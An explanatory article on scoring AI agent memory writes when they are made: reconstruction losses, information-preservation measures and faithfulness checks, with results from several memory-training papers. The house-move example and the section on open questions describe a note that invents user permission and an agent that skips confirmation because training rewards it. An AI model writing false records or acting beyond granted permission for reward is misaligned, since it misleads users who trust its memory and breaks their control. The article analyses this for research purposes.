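# Scoring AI memory when it is written: reconstruction, information preservation and faithfulness

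## What it means to score a memory at the moment it is written

A language model works on a limited span of text at a time, called its context window, and by default it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers who want it to remember things attach a memory store, such as a folder of text files, a database of short entries or one running summary. The store matters most for agents, which are systems where the model also takes actions such as calling tools and editing files. An agent may work on one project for weeks, and what it can recall of earlier work depends on the notes it wrote at the time. To train a model to write better notes, developers need a way to tell good notes from bad ones. They can wait to see whether a note helps with a later task, or they can judge it immediately, using only the note and the material it records.

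A *session* is one stretch of interaction, after which only the memory store carries over. A *memory write* is an addition, change or deletion that a system makes in a store it will read later. The *source* of a memory write is the material it should record, such as a conversation, a chunk of a document or the network's own past activations.

### The memory loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes the working of such an agent in two lines:

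$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The first line describes reading and acting. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, retrieves the relevant part $R(M_t, x_t)$ of its store $M_t$, and picks an action $a_t$ in view of its goals $g_t$. The second line describes writing. The update $U$ takes the old store, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward-like signal $r_t$, and returns the new store. In a well-designed system, $U$ not only appends but also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Actions determine what the agent writes to the store, which then shapes later actions. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

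Commercial products already run this loop. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the developer documentation for a feature of its Claude models, the model checks a directory of memory files before it starts a task, records what it learns as it works, and reads the files back in later conversations. It can create, rename or delete files, and replace or insert text in them. The system automatically instructs the model to assume that it may lose its context at any moment, along with anything it has not recorded.

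Du argues that recording everything is almost always wrong, because small talk and repetition make it harder to retrieve the entries that matter. Space is also limited. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, starts by loading only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever comes first. The agent can move detail into separate files and open them on demand, but it has to know from the index that they exist. It therefore has to choose what to save. Claude Code's rule is to save information that would be useful in a future conversation, so every memory write is a prediction about what later sessions will need.

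### Why it is hard to train the writer

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system into a writer, which turns an interaction into memory writes; a retriever, which finds entries relevant to a later request; and a reader, which answers from those entries. The writer is especially important because even a strong reader cannot reliably infer a fact that the writer never stored.

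Writers are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Rewarding success in later tasks, the obvious choice, works poorly, partly because the reward comes so late and so rarely. *Mem-T* (Yue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may carry out hundreds of memory operations over some 500 turns before it receives a single reward of 0 or 1. A given memory is also irrelevant to most later queries, and a long interaction can contain hundreds of useful facts but come with only a few test questions. A sound note that no question tests then gets no credit of its own, and it shares the penalty if a bad note in the same run spoils the final answer. When every attempt in a group fails the same question, all of them receive the same reward, so the model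 learns nothing from comparing them.

The reward also depends on more than the writer's work. A wrong answer may mean that the writer left the fact out, worded it badly or failed to replace an outdated entry, but it may equally mean that the retriever missed a good entry or that the reader misused it. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) adds that the fault may lie in the current session's write, in corrupted memory inherited from an earlier session, or in a later update that overwrote something useful. It also identifies a problem with popular training methods, which compare several attempts on the assumption that all of them faced the same situation. Once two attempts have written different things in the first session, they enter the second with different stores, so comparing their final rewards is no longer fair.

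A correct final answer is not much more informative. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRUSTMEM* that a correct answer can hide a harmful update that happened not to matter this time but stays in the store as a risk for later tasks. Some false notes also keep an agent from finding the evidence that would correct them. Du gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain software interface always fails with a certain parameter, and so never makes that call again.

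### Delayed and immediate scores

An *immediate score* rates a memory write during training, at the time of writing, using only the source and the memory. If $S$ is the source, $M$ the store before the write and $M'$ the store after it, an immediate score is some function $f(S, M, M')$, so it does not depend on any later request, answer or outcome. A *delayed score* rates the write by how well the system does on later tasks. Several research groups train on later success in this way.

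There are three kinds of immediate score. Reconstruction scores measure how closely a model can rebuild the source, or hidden parts of it, from the memory alone. Information-preservation scores measure how much of the source's information the memory keeps, using questions about the source or quantities from information theory. Faithfulness scores measure whether the source supports everything in the memory, which developers usually check with a *verifier*, a separate model that compares the memory with its source.

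All three are appealing because they avoid most of the difficulties just described. Every write gets a score, so feedback is dense. Training needs no later tasks, so nobody has to produce those tasks and their answers. In *MemTrain*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) train on unlabelled Wikipedia text, citing the cost and narrow variety of annotated problems. Training also does not have to assign credit across sessions. Two candidate writes that start from the same source and store differ only in what they write, so they can be compared fairly. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they rank candidate updates by their verifier's scores. They trust the ranking more than the size of the scores, which may be poorly calibrated.

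Immediate scores do have a price. Most of them require extra calls to another model for every write, and Fei and colleagues kept at most three recall questions and one trap question per chunk of about ten turns to hold that cost down. (A trap question checks that the writer left out something not worth storing, such as an assistant's generic encouragement.)

The two kinds of score are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions, because when a score arrives does not determine what it depends on. In *MemTrain*, Li and colleagues hide a name or number in a long document, let the model read the document chunk by chunk while it updates a memory of about a thousand tokens (word fragments), and reward it for recovering the hidden item. The reward is *task-agnostic*, meaning that its definition refers to no particular later task, but the main part of it arrives only after the model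 has read the whole document and updated its memory several times. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) instead credits a memory action with the reward of the current task and nothing after it. That credit arrives promptly, but it measures success at a task and does not compare the memory with a source.

*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. Before training, a strong model writes questions about each session, including its links to what the store already holds. During training, another model tries to answer them from the store right after the session's memory writes. This meets the definition of an immediate score because it depends on no later session. But the score still depends on retrieval and answering, and the model that writes the questions in effect determines which facts count.

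Many systems add the two kinds of score together. Yang and colleagues combine their verifier's score with a reward for later answers, and *CMI-Mem* (2026) adds an information-theoretic reward for each session to a reward for answering later questions. Fei and colleagues give questions that span several chunks twice the weight of questions about a single chunk. Good results from one of these systems therefore reflect the combined score, and are weak evidence of what an immediate score achieves alone.

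### A session with ten facts

A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a user spends one session planning a house move with an assistant, and that the session contains ten facts worth recording, all of similar length and none deducible from the others:

1. The family moves to Leeds on 3 March.
2. The van arrives at 8 a.m.
3. The new flat is on the third floor and has no lift.
4. The piano goes into storage.
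5. The user's daughter is allergic to peanuts.
6. The user works night shifts.
7. The user prefers written summaries to calls.
8. The cat needs medicine twice a day.
9. The deposit on the old flat is £900.
10. The user's brother has the spare key.

The store has room for four entries. The agent produces three candidate notes:

- **Note A** holds facts 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- **Note B** holds facts 5, 6, 7 and 8.
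- **Note C** holds facts 1, 2 and 3, and the claim that the user lets the assistant book services without asking first. The user gave no such permission anywhere in the session.

The two kinds of score may use different inputs to rate these notes:

| Input | Immediate score | Delayed score |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the planning session | Yes | Optional, to trace which write deserves credit |
| The store before the write | Yes | Not needed |
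| The note | Yes | Through whatever a later session retrieves from it |
| What the user asks for in a later session | No | Yes |
| What the agent then does or answers | No | Yes |
| Whether the later task succeeds | No | Yes |

A *MemBuilder*-style score counts as immediate if its questions come from the planning session and the existing store. If someone writes the questions after seeing what the user asks for next, the score is delayed, no matter how quickly it is computed during training.

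### Two open questions

An immediate score may not track a memory's *later usefulness*, which is how much the memory improves performance on tasks that come after it. Note A has the answer if the user returns to ask when the van arrives, but the allergy in Note B matters far more if the user wants help with a birthday cake. We can't tell from the planning session which request will come. Du notes that heavy compression can silently discard a rare fact that turns out to be critical three weeks later, and Fei and colleagues conclude that memory quality "must be measured downstream, after retrieval". *KEEPER* (2026) trains a text memory partly on a nearer target, predicting a reward-related label stored with each logged update, but it is only a hypothesis in the paper that this helps the memory keep facts about task progress. How well immediate scores predict later usefulness is an empirical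 question, and the answer could differ between the three families.

The other question is what training encourages the writer to do. Yan and colleagues describe memory as turning an agent's past actions into part of its future environment. A delayed score therefore rewards a note for anything it does to later sessions that raises their reward, whether it informs them or steers them. For example, an agent that reads the false permission in Note C may skip a confirmation, finish the booking sooner and receive a higher reward. A behaviour is *incentivised* in this sense if it would raise the score or reward that training optimises, whether or not anything in the system intends the result. Such incentives matter to people who treat the store as a record. Claude Code keeps its notes as plain text that users can open, edit and delete, and a user who checks them wants to learn what happened in the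 session.

Scoring a note when it is written doesn't reward it for steering later sessions, because the calculation leaves those sessions out. Researchers call training *myopic* when an action earns no credit for effects beyond the present step or session. But developers still compare finished systems by their performance over many sessions and keep the best, so this selection may reward a note's influence on later sessions.

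## Reconstruction: a good memory lets the original be rebuilt

If someone can rewrite a lost document from a note, they can also use the note to answer any question they could have answered from the document. Reconstruction scores test whether a memory allows this kind of rebuilding. A *reconstruction loss* penalizes the difference between the source and what a model can rebuild from the memory, and training lowers this loss by changing what the writer stores.

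Later requests are unknown when a memory is written, but a memory that allows a complete rebuild keeps any information from the source that they might need. Like other ways of scoring memory when it is written, reconstruction scores every write immediately, without labels or later tasks. It needs only the source, so any text or recording can be training material. Unlike *MemBuilder*, it needs no questions about the source, so no person or model has to decide which facts matter.

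A memory is nearly always smaller than its source, so a complete rebuild is impossible and the reconstruction loss determines what the memory leaves out. In the house-move session, Notes A and B each allow four of the ten facts to be rebuilt, so a reconstruction loss rates them about equally and gives the allergy no more weight than the piano. Note C allows three facts to be rebuilt, but it also adds a permission that the user never gave. A loss that counts only recovered facts does not penalise this invention, while one that compares the whole rebuilt session with the original does.

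### The Compressive Transformer

*Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest early test of these choices. It compared several ways of training a memory inside one network, though its scores are long out of date.

A Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers called an activation. In *attention*, each position forms a query, matches it against the stored activations of earlier positions, and averages them, weighted by how well they match. Transformer-XL reads text in windows and keeps the activations of recent windows so that the next ones can attend to them. When this memory is full, it discards the oldest activations. The later Compressive Transformer instead compresses them into a second, coarser memory.

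Each layer has a window of $n_s$ positions, an ordinary memory with $n_m$ slots and a compressed memory with $n_{cm}$ slots. When the network moves on to a new window:

1. The $n_s$ activations of the last window enter the ordinary memory.
2. The $n_s$ oldest activations leave it.
3. A compression function $f_c$ turns those into a smaller number of activations.
4. These enter the compressed memory, which drops its own oldest entries when it is full.

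The compression function has the form

$$f_c: \mathbb{R}^{n_s \times d} \rightarrow \mathbb{R}^{\lfloor n_s/c \rfloor \times d}$$

where $d$ is the length of an activation and $c$ is the compression rate. With $c = 3$, every three old activations become one. The layer attends to both memories in the same way. Across $l$ layers, the network can reach back $l \times (n_m + c\,n_{cm})$ positions, against $l \times n$ for a Transformer-XL with $n$ slots. Dividing the $n$ slots equally between the two memories at $c = 3$ therefore doubles the reach, at the same attention cost.

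Some compression functions have no parameters to train. Mean pooling averages each group of $c$ activations, max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension, and the "most-used" method keeps the activations that have received the most attention. A convolution computes a learned mixture of neighbouring activations, so it needs a training signal.

The obvious way to train the compression function is with the network's main loss, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of text. To do this, the gradient (how each parameter affects the loss) has to travel from the window that reads the memory back to the point where the network wrote it. This is *training through time*, and it takes a lot of computation when the memories are old. Rae and colleagues therefore also tried two local losses that they could compute during compression.

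The *auto-encoding loss* is reconstruction in its plainest form:

$$\mathcal{L}^{ae} = \lVert \text{old\_mem} - g(\text{new\_cm}) \rVert_2$$

Here $\text{old\_mem}$ is the block of old activations, $\text{new\_cm}$ is its compressed version, and $g$ is a second function trained to rebuild the original from the compressed version. The aim is for the compressed version to retain everything in the original.

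The *attention-reconstruction loss* compares what the network reads from the two versions. Rae and colleagues set it out in eight lines:

1. Set the loss to zero.
2. Go through the layers one at a time, doing lines 3 to 8 for each.
3. Take the current window's activations $h$ and stop gradients from flowing back through them.
4. Do the same for the old memories.
5. Reuse the layer's own attention matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, again with gradients stopped.
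6. Define reading from a memory $m$ as $\text{attn}(h, m) = \sigma\big((hQ)(mK)\big)(mV)$, where $\sigma$ turns the matches between queries and memories into weights.
7. Compress: $\text{new\_cm} = f_c(\text{old\_mem})$.
8. Add $\lVert \text{attn}(h, \text{old\_mem}) - \text{attn}(h, \text{new\_cm}) \rVert_2$ to the loss.

The loss is zero when the current window reads the same thing from the compressed memory as from the originals, so the compression function can drop information that no query attends to without raising the loss. The score therefore reflects a little more than a comparison of source and memory, because the queries act as a sample of how the network uses its memory. They come from the window that the network is processing now, which follows the old activations in the text, so the score can be computed at the time of writing without a later window.

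Stopping a gradient means treating a quantity as a fixed input, so that training can't alter whatever produced it. Lines 3 to 5 leave $f_c$ as the only thing this loss can change. Rae and colleagues report that letting the compression loss into the main network prevented learning. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a network can make its activations very easy to compress by making them all alike, which leaves them with no information. With the gradients stopped, the Transformer learns only to predict text and the compression function learns only to compress whatever the Transformer produces, so no constant is needed to balance the two losses. The network also isn't trained to improve the compression score by changing the material it will later have to remember.

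### How the losses compared

Rae and colleagues tested the methods on Enwik8, a standard benchmark of 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text. They measured bits per character, the average number of bits needed to encode the next character given the model's predictions, so lower is better. For each method they tried compression rates of 2, 3 and 4 and reported the best.

| Compression function | Training signal for it | Bits per character |
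|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Main loss, through time | 0.996 |
| Max pooling | None | 0.986 |
| Convolution | Auto-encoding | 0.984 |
| Mean pooling | None | 0.982 |
| Most-used | None | 0.980 |
| Dilated convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.977 |
| Convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.973 |

The compressor trained to keep everything did slightly worse than plain averaging, which involves no training. Part of the reason is that a half, a third or a quarter of the space can't hold everything, and the auto-encoding loss prioritizes reducing numerically large errors, even in information that attention never uses. A second cause is probably that this loss only requires that $g$ can unpack the compressed memory, but the network doesn't use $g$ to make predictions. Attention has to read the compressed memory directly, and an encoding that suits $g$ may not suit attention. Averages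 remain similar to the activations that the layer can already read.

The gaps are small, though, and the table gives one figure per method with no measure of spread. In the same paper, updating the parameters less often moved the Transformer-XL baseline from 0.995 to 0.984, a change as large as the gap between auto-encoding and the best method. It's fairer to say that auto-encoding brought no visible gain over averaging than that it did harm. The evidence for attention reconstruction is a bit firmer, because it ranked first and second with two different compression functions.

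The weak result for training through time is also only limited evidence against the method. To pass gradients into the compression function, Rae and colleagues unrolled the network over only twice the sequence length, and halved the batch size to fit the computation. In their main Enwik8 set-up, with a window of 768, a compression rate of 3 and 1,152 compressed slots, a compressed memory stays in the store for four or five windows during training, so a gradient that spans two windows covers only the beginning of that time. The comparison shows that gradients from a short span of later use trained the compressor badly, but it doesn't test a longer span.

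There is some evidence that memory improves when a network can learn what will be useful later. Hwang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TransformerFAM*, tested a network on recalling a key from the start of a long filler text. When they stopped the main loss's gradient at the stored activations, the network could recall only what was within its window, because it could no longer learn which stored information would be useful later. They recommend against stopping this gradient. Their objection concerns gradients from the prediction task, so it doesn't conflict with keeping a compression loss out of the main network.

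The Compressive Transformer as a whole did make its memories useful for predicting text. On PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919, it reached a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word on average, where lower is better) of 33.6, against 36.3 for Transformer-XL. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 2.6% better for the most frequent words and about 20% better for the rarest. This pattern would be expected if the extra memory supplied names and unusual terms from much earlier in the text. Attention usually falls as material gets older, but it rose at the boundary between ordinary and compressed memory. Rae and colleagues take this as a sign that the network preserved salient information.

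### A slot that can hold only one number

A small example shows the difference between the two losses. Suppose a source consists of two independent numbers, $x$ and $y$, each with mean zero. Attention never reads $x$, which has variance 100, and always reads $y$, which has variance 1. The memory has one slot, and the number left out is reconstructed as zero, the best available guess.

| Number stored | Average squared error in rebuilding the source | Average squared error in what attention reads |
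|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $y$ | 100 | 0 |

Minimising the squared error of the rebuild means storing $x$, which has never been of any use, whereas minimising the error in what attention reads means storing $y$. Auto-encoding works well as a measure of the source here, but the source contains a lot of unwanted information.

Attention reconstruction works only as well as present attention predicts later attention. Suppose that a later window reads $x$ with probability $p$ and $y$ otherwise. Storing $y$ then gives an expected loss of $100p$, and storing $x$ gives $1 - p$. Storing $x$, the number that present attention neglects, is therefore better once $p$ exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. In the same way, attention reconstruction can lose a rare fact that proves critical three weeks later.

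A model can also learn what to store from how well it predicts text. *DCT* (Chang and Ma, 2021) adds a small policy network to the Compressive Transformer. The network decides whether each block leaving the ordinary memory is moved to the compressed memory or discarded, and its reward depends on how well the Transformer then predicts text. On Enwik8 the score improved from 0.978 to 0.963 bits per character. The runs were small, with eight layers and a single GPU for at most ten days. The baseline is also surprisingly strong for its size, since the paper lists a published result of 1.06 for a 12-layer Transformer-XL. The result supports selective storage, but it is weak evidence until it is replicated.

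### Reconstruction in later latent memories

A *latent* memory consists of activations or learned vectors rather than text. Hwang and colleagues built one in which the network updates 64 memory activations after each block of 1,024 tokens and feeds them into the next block, so information can in principle be carried forward indefinitely. They also tried a reconstruction loss, for which the network had to regenerate each block's outputs from the updated memory and that block's queries. The loss was the squared difference between the regenerated and original outputs. Adding it did not improve performance.

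Hwang and colleagues report this negative result in a few lines of an appendix on failed ideas, without figures, so it is hard to say how thorough the attempt was. There are two reasons not to generalise from it. First, the memory in TransformerFAM is recurrent, with each version built on the last, whereas each entry in a Compressive Transformer comes from one compression. Second, the training data already included a reconstruction exercise. To encourage the network to remember long contexts, they picked 256 consecutive tokens at random from each 8,500-token example and made it repeat them at the end, at a tenth of the normal loss weight. An extra loss on activations may therefore have added little.

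Reconstruction is nevertheless common in recent systems that compress a long text into a few vectors for a language model to read. One model acts as the compressor and another tries to recover the text from the vectors. *When Less is More* (2026) describes this as the prevalent way to train such systems, and its own loss adds the prediction of the text that follows to exact recovery of the compressed part. Any departure from the original wording counts as lost information, although a summary could paraphrase freely. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) instructs the model to "Please repeat the context" and penalises the gap between its predictions when it has the full text and when it has only the compressed memory:

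$$\mathcal{L}_{recon} = D_{KL}\big(P_{\theta}(C \mid C) \,\|\, P_{\theta+\phi}(C \mid T_{buf})\big)$$

$C$ is the context, $T_{buf}$ the compressed memory, $\theta$ the frozen model and $\phi$ a small add-on used during compression. $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss was added because training on unrelated queries alone did too little to make the memory keep fine detail. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026) compresses each piece of text or image evidence into a single vector and offers reconstruction as an option. There, reconstruction guards against a different failure, in which the vector helps a search find the evidence but no longer holds its content.

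*Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025) raises the same objection as the toy case. An auto-encoding loss, $-\log P(C \mid \tilde{M})$ for a compressed memory $\tilde{M}$, pushes the compressor to recover every token regardless of its importance. The alternative loss, $-\log P(A \mid \tilde{M}, Q)$, scores only the answer $A$ to a question $Q$, so it teaches the compressor what people tend to ask. Many systems use both. *GMSA* (2025), for instance, first trains a compressor as an auto-encoder so that it learns to carry information at all, then fine-tunes it on downstream tasks so that it learns which information to favour.

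### Recovering masked words through several updates

A good text memory paraphrases its source, so requiring exact recovery makes little sense. *MemTrain*, from Li and colleagues, trains the model to recover only a hidden name or number. Each training document combines one main Wikipedia passage with 29 related passages and 120 random ones, in random order. The document is 24,000 to 40,000 tokens long, and the model reads it in at most eight chunks. The hidden item comes from the main passage, and the training program masks it everywhere in the document so that the model can't copy it.

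A second exercise, called intermediate memory recall, tests the memory along the way. The program picks a random point $k$ in the reading, takes the memory as it stood then, and shows the model an earlier chunk with one item masked. The model has to fill the gap in a single step. For attempt $i$ at a document, the total reward is

$$R_i = \mathbb{I}[\hat{y}_i = y] + \frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R^{I}_{i,j}$$

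The first term is 1 if the final answer $\hat{y}_i$ matches the masked item $y$ and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average score over $G = 8$ tries at the recall exercise, each scored 0 or 1, and is weighted by $\lambda = 0.5$.

Like the final answer, the recall exercise isn't a strictly immediate test of a memory write, because it depends on all the memory updates up to point $k$. Training then gives the same credit to every step of the attempt, including memory writes made after $k$, which can't have affected the recall result. So *MemTrain* keeps the main advantage of reconstruction, which is that it needs no labels, but assigns credit less precisely than it could by scoring each write.

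Li and colleagues tested the models on long-document questions that require combining several facts, with documents of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. They compared *MemTrain* with MemAgent, an existing method that rewards correct answers to such questions, and with *MemTrain* followed by MemAgent. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.97 | 20.80 |
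| *MemTrain* only | 56.15 | 45.41 |
| MemAgent only | 65.14 | 55.86 |
| *MemTrain*, then MemAgent | 70.31 | 73.53 |

The jump from the first row to the second overstates the benefit of reconstruction, because the untrained models read each document whole while the trained ones read it in chunks with a memory. The comparison with MemAgent is more informative. Reconstruction alone scored about ten points below training on the task itself, but using it before that training added 5 points for one model and nearly 18 for the other. The gain also carried over to answering questions with a search tool, where the average rose from 21.50 to 32.08 for the smaller model and from 23.94 to 32.44 for the larger.

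Some of this advantage comes from extra training. When Li and colleagues instead trained the smaller model for up to 300 more steps with MemAgent, the *MemTrain* version's lead fell from 5.17 points to 2.64 at the best checkpoint.

The ablations, which removed parts of the method, show where the benefit comes from. Without the recall exercise, the smaller model's average fell from 70.31 to 63.28, below the 65.14 that MemAgent reached with no reconstruction training. The masked item at the end of the document therefore did not help by itself. In another variant, the model still practised recall, but the result no longer counted towards the reward for writing memories. This version did better than the one without recall on documents up to 56,000 tokens, but its scores fell sharply on longer ones. Practice at reading a memory probably helps for a while, but over many updates the writer probably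 needs its own signal about whether earlier material has survived.

One of their examples shows how that signal helps. The question is where the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* lives. The first chunk mentions that Adriana Trigiani, a film director, lives in Greenwich Village, but does not mention the film. The second chunk names her as its director. The model trained only with MemAgent treated the first chunk as unrelated to the question, stored nothing about her, and could not answer. The model with *MemTrain* had stored her location. A model that stores only what looks relevant at the time will lose facts that become relevant later, and a reconstruction reward counteracts this.

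### An immediate score for summaries

A stricter version of the idea scores each summary as soon as the model writes it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a small model of two billion parameters to condense the history of a working agent when it grows too long. The training loop runs as follows:

1. The summariser reads the part of the history that is about to disappear and writes a summary.
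2. The program divides that history into blocks of roughly 512 tokens and masks half of them at random.
3. A larger frozen model sees the summary, the unmasked blocks and the context that the agent will keep, and tries to write out the missing blocks.
4. Another model judges each attempt for recall (how much of the missing content it recovered) and precision (how much of what it wrote the original supports).

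The reward for a summary $S$ is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of masked blocks, $r_i$ and $p_i$ are the recall and precision for block $i$, and the last term charges for length relative to the maximum allowed, $L_{\max}$. No later task enters the calculation. The judge compares meaning, so the summariser is free to paraphrase, and the charge for length stops it from copying out the whole history. The sum stands in for how much the summary reduces uncertainty about the missing blocks, a quantity that other methods try to estimate directly.

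Because half the blocks stay unmasked, a summary earns credit only for what those blocks don't reveal, yet the agent will later see none of them. If a file path appears in five blocks of a debugging session, the masking hides all five only about once in 32 draws. Otherwise, the frozen model can copy the path from a visible block. The reward therefore undervalues information that the history repeats often, which may be exactly what the agent will keep needing.

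Zhang and colleagues tested the summariser on web research (DeepSearchQA), on fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) and on questions about long conversation histories (LongMemEval-S). The comparisons included the same small model without the training, and CoMem, a summariser trained on the behaviour of the agent that reads its summaries. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| What the agent reads | Web research | Software faults | Conversation histories |
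|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Its own summaries | 0.44 | 0.56 | not reported |
| Summaries by the untrained small model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summaries by CoMem | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Summaries by SumOne | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

On the two agent tasks, SumOne kept most of the performance of the full history at about a quarter of its cost. It also beat CoMem, a summariser trained on later use, though the two differ in more than the training signal. The web-research result is the strongest evidence for an immediate reconstruction score, because training raised the same small model's performance from 0.29 to 0.48 while its summaries grew from 8% to 10% of the original length.

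SumOne's results on conversations are less impressive. Its summaries kept 11% of the text against 6% for the untrained model, so some of its four-point lead may come from the extra length. It scored lower than the untrained model on questions that combine several sessions, 0.41 against 0.51. On questions about facts that had changed over time, it scored 0.43 against the untrained model's 0.24, but CoMem reached 0.61. Changed facts are hard for reconstruction because the source contains both the old and new values. A summary earns credit for preserving either, but a user who asks for a current address wants only the new one.

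## Information preservation: a good memory answers what the source answers

On the information-preservation view, a good memory keeps as much as possible of what a reader could learn from the source, within a length limit, and the exact wording doesn't matter. A note can reword every sentence of a conversation and still answer any question the conversation answers. For someone waiting for the van, "Van 8 a.m." is as useful as the user's original message.

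The best argument for scoring a memory by the information it preserves is that, like reconstruction, this needs no guess about later requests. A score that favours important facts includes such a guess, and if the guess is wrong, the writer leaves out facts that are needed later. The information a memory preserves also limits what every later session can achieve, and information theory makes this limit exact.

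### Mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The *entropy* of a source, $H(X)$, is a reader's average uncertainty about it before seeing anything. *Mutual information* is the amount by which reading the memory $M$ reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(X;M) = H(X) - H(X \mid M)$$

Here $H(X \mid M)$ is the uncertainty about the source that remains after reading the memory. Mutual information is zero if the memory is independent of the source, and it equals $H(X)$ if the memory lets a reader recover the source completely.

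Suppose a source consists of ten independent yes/no facts, such as whether the new flat has a lift, and each is equally likely to be true or false. The source's entropy is ten bits. A memory that records only four of the facts leaves six bits of uncertainty about the source, so the mutual information between the source and the memory is four bits.

The *data processing inequality* is the theorem that processing a text can't add information about anything else. Let $Y$ be the answer to a later question, and suppose that the writer learns about $Y$ only from the source. Then

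$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;X) \quad \text{and} \quad I(Y;M) \le I(X;M)$$

The left-hand inequality means that a memory can't hold more information about the answer than the source did. The right-hand one means that it can't hold more about the answer than the total information it kept from the source, so a four-bit memory can't supply a five-bit answer, however good the reader. Rewriting a memory is also processing, so an agent that repeatedly condenses its notes can lose information but can't regain it without going back to the source. A reader may still answer some questions from general knowledge, because the inequalities limit only what the memory contributes.

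These are upper limits, and a memory may fall far below them. Four bits may include nothing about a one-bit answer.

### Which four bits?

Suppose that a later session asks about one of the ten facts, each equally likely, and that the agent tosses a coin when its memory lacks the answer. A memory that holds four facts contains the answer 40% of the time, so accuracy is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ whichever four it holds. Each further fact adds 0.05. Among memories that simply record facts, ranking by mutual information therefore gives the same order as ranking by accuracy in later sessions, without having to wait for those sessions.

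Now suppose that the questions only ever concern two of the ten facts, with equal probability. There are 210 ways to choose four facts from ten, and all of them preserve four bits:

| Of the two facts that matter, the memory holds | Ways to choose the four facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 0.5 |
| One | 112 | 0.75 |
| Both | 28 | 1.0 |

A third of these equally informative memories are no better than having no memory. An eight-bit memory that holds neither of the facts that matter scores 0.5, while a two-bit memory that holds both scores 1.0.

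The average over all 210 choices is still 0.7, so a writer who picks four facts at random can expect that accuracy whatever the questions are. In this sense, preserving information is a sound aim for a writer who knows nothing about future questions. But writers usually know something, for example that an allergy will matter for longer than a piano, and neither mutual information nor a reconstruction loss reflects that knowledge.

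Scoring a memory by the bits it preserves also gives more weight to facts that are hard to guess, regardless of how much they matter. A random ten-character booking reference made of letters and digits carries about 52 bits, while the answer to whether the daughter has a peanut allergy carries at most one. Under a length limit, a writer that maximises bits would save the reference first.

### Scores from research on summaries

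Researchers who evaluate summaries worked on this problem long before language models kept notes. In 1998 Hovy and Lin proposed the Shannon Game, in which three players guess the text of a document. One has the document, another has only a summary, and the third has nothing. A good summary reduces the number of guesses the second player needs. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) recounts that the players' numbers of guesses differed by about an order of magnitude. It also notes that guessing without help sometimes took over three hours, which made the game too slow for regular use.

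Later work used language models to do the guessing. *Fill in the BLANC* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon, 2020) hides words in a document and has a model fill them in with and without the summary. The summary's score, BLANC, is how much it improves the model's guesses. BLANC agreed with human ratings about as well as the ROUGE measures, which count the words a summary shares with human-written reference summaries, but BLANC needs no references. A follow-up, *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), reported settings at which BLANC was about as sensitive as a human annotator to almost all the qualities that people rate. The Shannon Score, from *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, applies the same approach with other language models and gives it a basis in information theory.

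These are reconstruction scores like SumOne's, and they have an exact connection to mutual information. For any model $q$ that predicts the source from the memory,

$$I(X;M) \ge H(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(X \mid M)\big]$$

The source's entropy doesn't depend on the memory, so predicting the source better from the memory raises the guaranteed minimum amount of information the memory preserves. But this information covers the whole text, including its wording, so a score that ignores wording has to compare something else.

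Question-answering measures compare answers. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, proposed a measure called QAGS, which works in three steps:

1. A model picks out names and key phrases in the summary and writes a question for each.
2. Another model answers the questions from the source.
3. The score is the similarity between these answers and the summary's own.

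QAGS takes its questions from the summary, so it can't detect omissions, although it is often grouped with measures of preserved information. In the house-move session, Notes A and B would both get full marks, as would a note that contained one correct fact and nothing else. QAGS would penalise Note C for its invented permission, so it tests faithfulness, as do checks on whether the source entails each claim.

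*QuestEval* (2021) adds questions written from the source. A model answers each question from the summary and again from the source, and the agreement between the answers gives a recall score (*QFS-Composer*, 2026). If each of the ten facts in the house-move session produced one question, Notes A and B would score 4 out of 10 and Note C would score 3. This score measures coverage directly, and it corrects the problem with the booking reference because each fact counts once, however many bits it carries.

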